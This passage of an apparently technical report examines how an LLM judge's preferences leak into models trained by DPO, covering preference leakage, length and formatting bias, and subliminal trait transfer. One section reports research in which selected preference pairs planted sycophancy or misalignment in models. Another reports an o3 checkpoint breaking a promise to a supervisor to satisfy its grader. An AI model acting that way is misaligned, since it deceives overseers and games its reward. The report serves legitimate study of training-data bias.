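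With one reference and one rollout per prompt, the filter arm would lose a prompt whenever the rollout won. To keep the prompts the same across arms, the builders could collect three references and four rollouts for each prompt, which gives 12 possible comparisons. They would judge each comparison in both orders and discard ties and inconsistent verdicts. *MetaCurate* supports this last step, since its judges often changed their preference when the order of two closely ranked trajectories was swapped.

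For each prompt with at least one reference win, the builders would then draw one of the remaining comparisons at random. Three of the arms would use the same pairs and differ only in their labels. The filter arm would also use these pairs, but would replace any that the rollout had won with another comparison from the same prompt that the reference had won. This design would not measure any benefit or harm from the filter's shift towards hard prompts, which would need a separate test.

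The experiment would work only if rollouts won fairly often. If the reference won 95% of the comparisons, the first three arms would have nearly identical data. The builders would therefore start by counting the rollouts' wins. If there were too few, they could use a stronger model or weaker references.

The tasks should have answers that a program can check. Before training, the builders should list features that distinguish the references from the rollouts, such as the use of tables or the number of tool calls. After training, they should measure those features in each model's output. If the calculation is right, the features should increase most in the two arms that always choose the reference.

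One run per arm wouldn't be enough. With 800 test tasks and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two arms has a standard error of about 2.5 points from the choice of tasks alone. Training adds more variation, as Chen and Yuille's repeated runs showed.

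## Evidence that models pick up the judge's preferences

A judge's verdicts decide which trajectories a model learns to favour, so a judge that prefers headings can produce a model that uses more of them. The model can also learn the writer's habits from the text of the chosen trajectories, and the judge may prefer those habits if it and the writer come from the same developer. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured something close to each of these effects in *Preference Leakage* and found that the text had a much larger effect than the verdicts.

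### The preference leakage score

Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a model because the model trained on text from a generator related to the judge. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers by SFT, then had the three generators judge the resulting models against each other. The table shows two judges' verdicts on AlpacaEval 2.

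| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, which is 19.9% higher in relative terms than its average of 45.95% across the two judges. Gemini's student won 63.2% when Gemini was the judge, 16.9% higher than its average of 54.05%. The preference leakage score is the mean of these two relative increases, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the number of percentage points a student gains when its own teacher is the judge instead of the other model, which is 18.3 here.

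On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder questions, the same pair scored 28.7%, which brought its average to 23.6%. The Llama and Gemini pair averaged 16.4%, but the GPT-4o and Llama pair averaged −0.1%. A score near zero doesn't prove that the judges are unbiased, because two judges that favor the same habits would agree about which student was better, and the score would not detect their shared bias.

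For the DPO test, the team first trained Mistral-7B on answers written by people. They then took two answers to each prompt, had GPT-4o or Gemini pick the better one, and trained on the resulting pairs. The average score was 5.2%, with 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. An effect this small is hard to tell from noise, since rewording the judges' prompt moved the SFT students' Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%. A version without any such training, in which the model only saw four of a generator's answers as examples, scored −2.7%.

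Li and colleagues also repeated the SFT experiment with judges that were related to the generator but not identical to it.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the SFT data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same developer but a different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

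The third row is the closest match to FinTrace, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge and about a third of the references came from Claude Opus 4.6. Leakage fell roughly in proportion when Li and colleagues mixed in data from other sources, which would suggest a score of about 3% for FinTrace from the text alone, though FinTrace used different models on a different task.

### Style without recognition

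When Li and colleagues asked the judges which answers came from their own student models, the judges did no better than guessing. But a small classifier trained on the same answers identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the text did contain evidence of its origin. A judge can favor a familiar style without being able to identify its source, so hiding the source from the judge, as FinTrace's prompt does, won't prevent this bias.

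To find out which features mattered, the team had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers, removing one kind at a time while keeping the content. Removing stylistic features such as tone and sentence rhythm cut the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. For the Llama and Gemini pair, the score fell less, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. Some of the remaining leakage may come from the features that each rewrite left in place. The students' answers may also have differed in content, with the two judges disagreeing about which kind of answer was better.

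Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on writing and programming, where more than one answer can be good. In FinTrace's prompt, coherence is probably the criterion that leaves the most room for the judge's taste.

### Why 5.2% may understate the filter's effect

In Li and colleagues' DPO test, the judges supplied the labels, but the generators' text had no special role. The reference-wins filter combines two routes by which a model can pick up the judge's preferences, the training text and the judge's decisions. The chosen text always comes from the reference writers, some of them related to the judge, and the filter then removes the pairs in which the judge rated the rollout at least as highly as the reference.

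The routes also reinforce each other. After filtering, the implicit reward is log(p/q) + s, so the judge's preferences (s) add to the existing differences between the reference writer and the model (log(p/q)). Blank and colleagues found that DPO can also strengthen a writer's habits more than SFT does.

However, the models may already have learned much of the shared style during FinTrace's SFT stage. Li and colleagues didn't test related text and related verdicts together, so the size of the joint effect is unknown.

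### Longer answers and more bold text

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that labels alone can change a model's habits. The model to be trained generated five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen example and the lowest-scoring one the rejected example. Because the same model wrote both, a difference between writers can't explain the results.

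The table shows how Gemma-2-9B's answers changed after one pass of DPO with three reward models. The middle columns cover pairs whose answers differed in the feature, so 50% would mean no tendency either way.

| Reward model | Chosen answer was longer | Chosen answer had more bold text | Average length after DPO (characters) | Bold passages per answer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | – | 1,323 | 7.4 |
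| GRM, 2B | 54.9% | 65.3% | 1,538 | 10.6 |
| FsfairX, 7B | 63.2% | 67.1% | 1,612 | 9.3 |
| INF, 70B | 50.8% | 66.8% | 1,669 | 9.9 |

Training with each of the three reward models made the answers longer and added bold text. INF chose the longer answer only about half the time, yet the model trained with it produced the longest answers. Perhaps the length gap was larger when the longer answer won than when it lost, or the model learned to include something else that takes up space, such as extra examples. Builders therefore can't rule out a length effect just by counting how often the longer answer wins. Not every preference carries over to the trained model. INF favoured answers with more exclamation marks 65% of the time, but the model trained with it used slightly fewer than before.

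These labelers were reward models, which output a score, not language models following written instructions. Geng and colleagues found a similar result with a language-model judge. They labeled the same answers once with GPT-4o and once by assuming that the larger model's answer was better. DPO on GPT-4o's labels produced a model whose answers were about 200 characters longer.

### Hidden traits

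Builders can measure length and bold text, but they would find it much harder to notice a trait that has no visible connection to the training data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge can pass on such a trait through its labels. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the model, instructed to love a certain animal, such as cats. The team measured how much this instruction raised the probability that the judge assigned to each sequence. The sequence with the largest increase became the chosen example, and the one with the smallest became the rejected one.

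After DPO on these pairs, the model's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. With the labels swapped, it was 7.9 points lower. The effect was about as large for lions, but there was almost none for pandas.

This procedure uses the judge's internal probabilities, which ordinary judging doesn't. When the judge compared two sequences and named its choice, as FinTrace's judge does, its preferences didn't transfer reliably. In the cat experiment, the model trained on the judge's choices never showed a stronger preference for cats than the model trained on the reverse of those choices. Using a judge that had acquired the preference through training helped for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

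Selecting pairs from an ordinary dataset can also plant a trait. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, score each existing preference pair by how much a system prompt s, such as an instruction to reply in Spanish, increases a model's preference for the chosen answer:

w = [ log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s) ] − [ log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x) ]

The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a model on them without the system prompt. A model trained this way replied in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. The proposed explanation is that most pairs correlate slightly, positively or negatively, with any given behaviour. A single pair has no noticeable effect, but the effects of thousands of pairs correlated in the same direction add up.

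*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied the method to two more worrying traits, sycophancy and misalignment. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to transmit one trait or the other. DPO on the selected pairs increased the target trait in all five models tested, four of which were unrelated to the OLMo model. Training on a random subset of the pairs had less effect. The experiment used only the first 20 tokens of each answer, so it's less clear how well the method works with full answers.

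A judge filtering for quality selects for a given trait much less strongly. If the pairs' leanings towards a trait are normally distributed, the top 25,000 of 740,000 pairs would average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. If a filter instead keeps the half of the pairs that its judge scores highest, and those scores have a correlation of only 0.1 with the trait, the average shifts by 0.08 standard deviations, about 1/28 as much. In a file of 5,000 pairs, that would still be more than five times the typical shift due to chance. Whether such a small shift would visibly change a model is an open question, and these experiments don't settle it because they selected for a trait on purpose.

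Models can also pick up hidden traits from the text itself. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), models passed on animal preferences through eight kinds of task, even after rules and a GPT-4.1 judge had filtered out references to the trait. The strength varied a lot. In summarisation, a preference for whales transferred at close to 100%, but one for giraffes didn't transfer at all. The theory behind this effect applies when the writer is a fine-tuned version of the student. FinTrace doesn't meet that condition, because models from other developers wrote its references. Selection can plant a trait even when the writer and student aren't related in this way.

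### A contrast from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a grader repeatedly scores a model's new answers, so the model can discover whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such training makes a model act on its beliefs about the grader. The study used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

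The team fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but breaking the promise would let it finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
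|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints also agreed more with the grader on neutral matters, such as single or double quotation marks. But on two of the four main tests the increase was smaller, and for some comparisons the change was uncertain or slightly negative.

A model that has picked up a judge's preference for headings will use them whatever it believes about the judge. The late o3 checkpoint was instead following its grader, since its behaviour changed when its beliefs about the grader changed. FinTrace's DPO stage gives a model much less opportunity to learn to follow a grader this way, because the judge finishes its work before training begins. The o3 results are therefore more a warning about continued training against a grader than evidence about a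 single round of DPO.

### The case for trusting the judge's preferences

A model trained on a fixed dataset can learn only from differences already in its pairs. It can't find a new answer during training that fools the judge and be rewarded for it. This can happen when training keeps sampling and judging new answers, which may be why some of Oh and colleagues' models got worse on standard benchmarks.

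This protection is limited because DPO can exaggerate a feature that is already in the data, as it did with bold headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment. The protection also weakens if builders repeat the procedure with new rollouts and the same judge, because the model can adapt further to that judge in each round.

A judge's preferences can also reflect real quality. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiment, DPO raised Gemma's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.4% to between 55.3% and 59.0%. This evidence is not decisive, because the benchmark's judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which might share the reward models' preference for bold text.

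*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a model can learn something useful from even a fairly weak judge when the judge has a source to check against. Qwen2.5-7B wrote questions based on passages of text, answered them, and graded its own answers with a rubric that also drew on the passage. DPO on the best and worst answers raised the model's IFEval score from 31.8% to 36.7%, and the instruction-tuned version's score from 70.3% to 72.3%. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit, so a judge's taste can't have inflated these scores.

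### Testing for learned preferences

The simplest test is to evaluate the trained model with a judge from a different developer. If the gain from DPO shrinks, part of it was probably specific to the original judge. But judges from different developers can share preferences, such as the preference for markdown that Soumik measured in several developers' models. Ratings from people who don't know which model wrote which answer are therefore a valuable second check.

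Such a check needs a fairly large sample. A leakage score of 5.2% corresponds to a difference of about 5 points in win rate. With 100 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is also 5 points, so an effect of that size could not be distinguished from noise. With 1,600 comparisons, the standard error falls to 1.25 points.

Builders can also look for the judge's influence before training, by comparing the pairs that the filter kept with those it dropped because the rollout won. A habit that merely separates the two writers will show up equally in both groups. A habit that the judge likes will be more common among the references it kept. In the example with style B, 64 of 100 comparisons have a B reference and an A rollout, and 4 have the reverse. If the judge favours B by 3 to 1, the two groups look like this:

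| Group | B reference, A rollout | A reference, B rollout | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 48 | 1 | 48 to 1 |
| Dropped | 16 | 3 | 16 to 3 |

The odds in the kept group are 9 times those in the dropped group. The square root of this ratio, 3, recovers the strength of the judge's preference. With an unbiased judge, the odds would be 16 to 1 in both groups.

This test takes almost no extra work because the builders already have the verdicts, but it can't distinguish a bias from a sound preference. If answers in style B were more accurate, a good judge would also favour them. The builders would need to repeat the comparison on pairs whose final answers are equally correct. They should also run it separately for each type of prompt, since Curci and colleagues point out that a habit can predict the label better within one type than across the whole dataset.

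Hidden traits need a different test, so *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* searches for a system prompt that lowers the DPO loss on the data. A language model then reads the prompt and predicts how training would change the model's behaviour. For nearly all the models, at least one of three searches on the pairs selected for sycophancy or misalignment produced a prompt that revealed the trait, while searches on randomly chosen pairs almost never did. The test could also produce misleading clues, such as a digression about carbohydrates in one of the recovered prompts about sycophancy.

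### Reducing the judge's influence

The easiest remedy is to match the length of the two answers. The LLM-jp-4 team limited the ratio of lengths, and Huang and colleagues dropped pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 words. Huang's models improved, but the main results don't show how much this rule contributed. The rule also wouldn't affect other habits, such as using bold text.

Penalising length in the judge's score is riskier. When Shinoda and colleagues subtracted a small amount from GRM's score for each character in an answer, DPO shortened Llama-3-8B's answers from 1,968 characters to 1,571. Compared with DPO on GRM's ordinary scores, the penalty raised the model's length-corrected win rate from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered its uncorrected win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. The penalty also increased Gemma's use of exclamation marks, which suggests that suppressing one habit can give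 others more influence.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) balances style by using ties, which the reference-wins filter discards. Ties are pairs whose answers state the same fact in different styles, and the method labels them in the opposite direction from the other pairs. If a share p of the pairs differ in fact and the rest are ties, each tie gets a weight of p/(1 − p). In a dataset of references and rollouts with 60 decided pairs and 40 ties, each tie would have the rollout as the chosen example and count 1.5 times. The effects of the two groups on style would then cancel.

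The style effects cancel exactly only at the start of training, and only if the average difference in style is the same in both groups. The method can still leave some bias when correct facts tend to occur with a certain style. It also needs a reliable way to find ties. A judge that favors the references' style might call a true tie a win for the reference, so it would be better to compare the facts directly.

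Calibration corrects the judge instead of the pairs. Li and colleagues tested several calibration methods on pairs that people had already judged. GPT-4 was the judge, and one answer in each pair came from a model related to it. The researchers measured "error bias", the difference between two error rates. If GPT-4 picked the related model's answer in 30% of the cases where people preferred the other one, and made the opposite mistake in 12.2% of cases, the error bias would be 17.8.

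| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text before judging | 18.7 |
| One correction for all cases | 20.7 |
| A separate correction based on similar cases | 7.3 |

Only the last method made a large difference. Paraphrasing failed, even though rewriting the students' answers had roughly halved the leakage score for one pair of models. The experiments used different judges and data, so removing style may help in some settings and not in others. Li and colleagues didn't train a model on the corrected verdicts, so it isn't known whether calibration would make the model's habits less like the judge's.

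The most direct remedy is to stop relying on the judge's preferences wherever another measure can determine which response is better. *RLearner-LLM* (Bao, Denny and colleagues, 2026) did this partially for models that explain the answers to exam questions. It combined a language model's rating with a score from a classifier that estimates whether the explanation implies the correct answer. DPO on the combined scores improved the classifier's score in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject. For LLaMA-2-13B on one set of biology questions, the classifier's score rose from 0.06 to 0.32.

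The same kind of classifier helped choose the training pairs and measured the result, so some of this gain may come from the model learning to produce text the classifier scores highly. The classifier rewarded short snippets that repeated the answer when it was used alone. An automatic check can also have biases that a model can exploit, especially when the check is itself a trained model.

For financial questions like FinTrace's, a program could compare the final figures with known values from the data service. The filter would then keep a pair only if the reference was right and the rollout was wrong, regardless of how either was presented. This would remove the judge's preferences from the labels, though the chosen text would still reflect its writers' habits.
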